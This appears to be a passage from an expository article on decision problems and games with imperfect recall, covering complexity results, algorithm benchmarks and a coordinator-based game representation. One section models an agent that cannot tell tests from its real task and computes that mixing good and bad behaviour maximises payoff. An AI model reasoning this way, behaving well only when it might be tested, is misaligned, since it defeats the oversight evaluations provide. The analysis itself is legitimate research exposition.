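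*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* explains that every decision problem of this kind amounts to maximising a polynomial, and that maximising any polynomial over probabilities can be turned into a decision problem. An example is 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. A fair coin selects one of the two terms. For 2*x*²*y*, the agent passes through information set *x* twice and *y* once, and gets 4 if it continues every time. For −3*xyz*, it passes through *x*, *y* and *z* once each, and gets −6 if it continues every time. All other outcomes pay 0. Each term is selected with probability 1/2, so the expected payoff is the original polynomial. The square requires absent-mindedness, because the agent visits *x* twice on one path.

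If the polynomial is concave, every local maximum is global. But checking for concavity is hard for games with imperfect recall, according to *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025).

### How hard the problems are

Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that finding a best plan without perfect recall is NP-hard, even for a single agent facing only chance. Etessami notes that such problems can easily encode 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*" can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

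One way to encode satisfiability uses the same kind of forgetting as the coin example. Chance picks a clause, and the agent sees it and names one of its variables. The agent then forgets the clause, sees only the variable's name, and declares the variable true or false. It gets a payoff of 1 if this declaration makes the clause true. A plan for the declarations assigns one truth value to each variable, so the agent can guarantee a payoff of 1 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. An agent that remembered the clause could always get 1.

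Finding approximate answers is also hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* reports that, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/8, it is NP-complete to tell whether some strategy reaches a target payoff or every strategy falls short of it by at least ε.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* classifies games between two players with opposed interests who always know how many actions have been taken. The table covers the problem of deciding whether the payoff the first player can guarantee reaches a threshold or falls short of it by more than a given margin.

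| Who may lack perfect recall | Mixed strategies | Behaviour strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first player | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Both players | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to questions in NP. When both players may forget, the results hold even without chance moves.

Computational complexity also depends on what players forget. If players have A-loss recall, meaning that any memory loss can be traced to forgetting their own earlier choices, the paper's algorithm for mixed strategies runs in polynomial time, but the problem for behaviour strategies can remain Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

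### Comparing algorithms

Forgetful players appear in team games, compressed models of large games, tests in which an AI agent must not be able to tell simulation from reality, and systems that must delete private data. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compares eight algorithms on 61 problems, the largest of which have millions of nodes. Because finding the best plan is hard, most of these algorithms search for a *first-order optimum*, a plan that no small change improves to first order. These are the plans that pass modified multiself consistency, the test in which the driver reconsiders only the present action.

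In one group of problems, an agent undergoes tests before its real task and can't tell the two apart. Suppose that before each possible test, the tester goes ahead with probability 4/5, and runs at most two tests. Behaving badly in a test ends everything with a payoff of 0. In the real task, behaving badly pays 10 and behaving well pays 1. If the agent behaves well with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff is

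(0.2 + 0.16*p* + 0.64*p*²)(10 − 9*p*).

Always behaving badly (*p* = 0) has a payoff of 2, and it is a first-order optimum because a small increase in *p* lowers the payoff. But the best choice is *p* ≈ 0.55, with a payoff of about 2.43. An algorithm that starts close to *p* = 0 may therefore stop at the worse plan.

A second group resembles the game Battleship, except that the agent forgets its misses. The remaining problems are random trees.

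Gradient methods repeatedly change all the probabilities a little in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. *Regret matching* keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the agent's current strategy. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities in proportion to those totals. A variant called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero. The commercial solver Gurobi searches for the best plan overall.

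| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi was slow even on small problems. It took 84 seconds on one with about 1,000 nodes, while gradient descent found an equally good plan in 0.13 seconds.

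The results for regret matching and AMSGrad are closer than the paper suggests in its headline claim that regret matching consistently wins. AMSGrad converged more often, but it used the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune. On a Battleship-like problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes to a plan worth 15.87. Regret matching took 2 hours and 22 minutes but found a better plan, worth 16.36.

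In the main results, the faster methods reached the best payoff on the problems where Gurobi established it. But on a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a plan worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while AMSGrad and regret matching reached only 0.65.

### Replacing a forgetful player with a coordinator

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* takes a different approach, which works for mixed strategies. It turns a game with forgetful players into an equivalent one with perfect recall by replacing each forgetful player with a coordinator who knows only what that player will never forget. The coordinator selects a *prescription* instead of a single action. A prescription specifies a choice for every information set the player might be in.

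For the agent that forgets the coin, the coordinator never sees the coin. It first selects one of four rules for the button, then sees which button the agent presses. If the rule was "a after heads, b after tails", the button reveals the coin, so the coordinator can select a different guess for each side. If the rule was "always a", it has to select one guess for both Ha and Ta. The two rules that reveal the coin allow four combinations of guesses each, and the two constant rules allow two guesses each. That makes 12 plans, one for each pair of outcomes this agent can bring about. The coordinator has perfect recall, so the sequence form applies again.

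The new game can be exponentially larger than the original. The paper reduces its size by merging situations in which the coordinator considers the same nodes possible. If the original game has *n* nodes and at most *b* choices at each, the merged structure for one player has at most

*n*(*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1)

edges. The number *k* measures how much the players can forget, and it is 1 if they have perfect recall.

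In experiments on small poker games, the new method's performance depended heavily on *k*. A three-player version of Leduc poker, in which two players form a team, has 1.3 million nodes, but *k* is only 4. The new method took 18 seconds to build the merged structure and 11 seconds to find an equilibrium to within 0.001. An older method, which gradually adds plans to a short list, hadn't finished after six hours. A three-player version of Kuhn poker with 12 cards has only 33,001 nodes, but *k* is 24. The new method ran out of memory, while the older one solved the game in less than a second.
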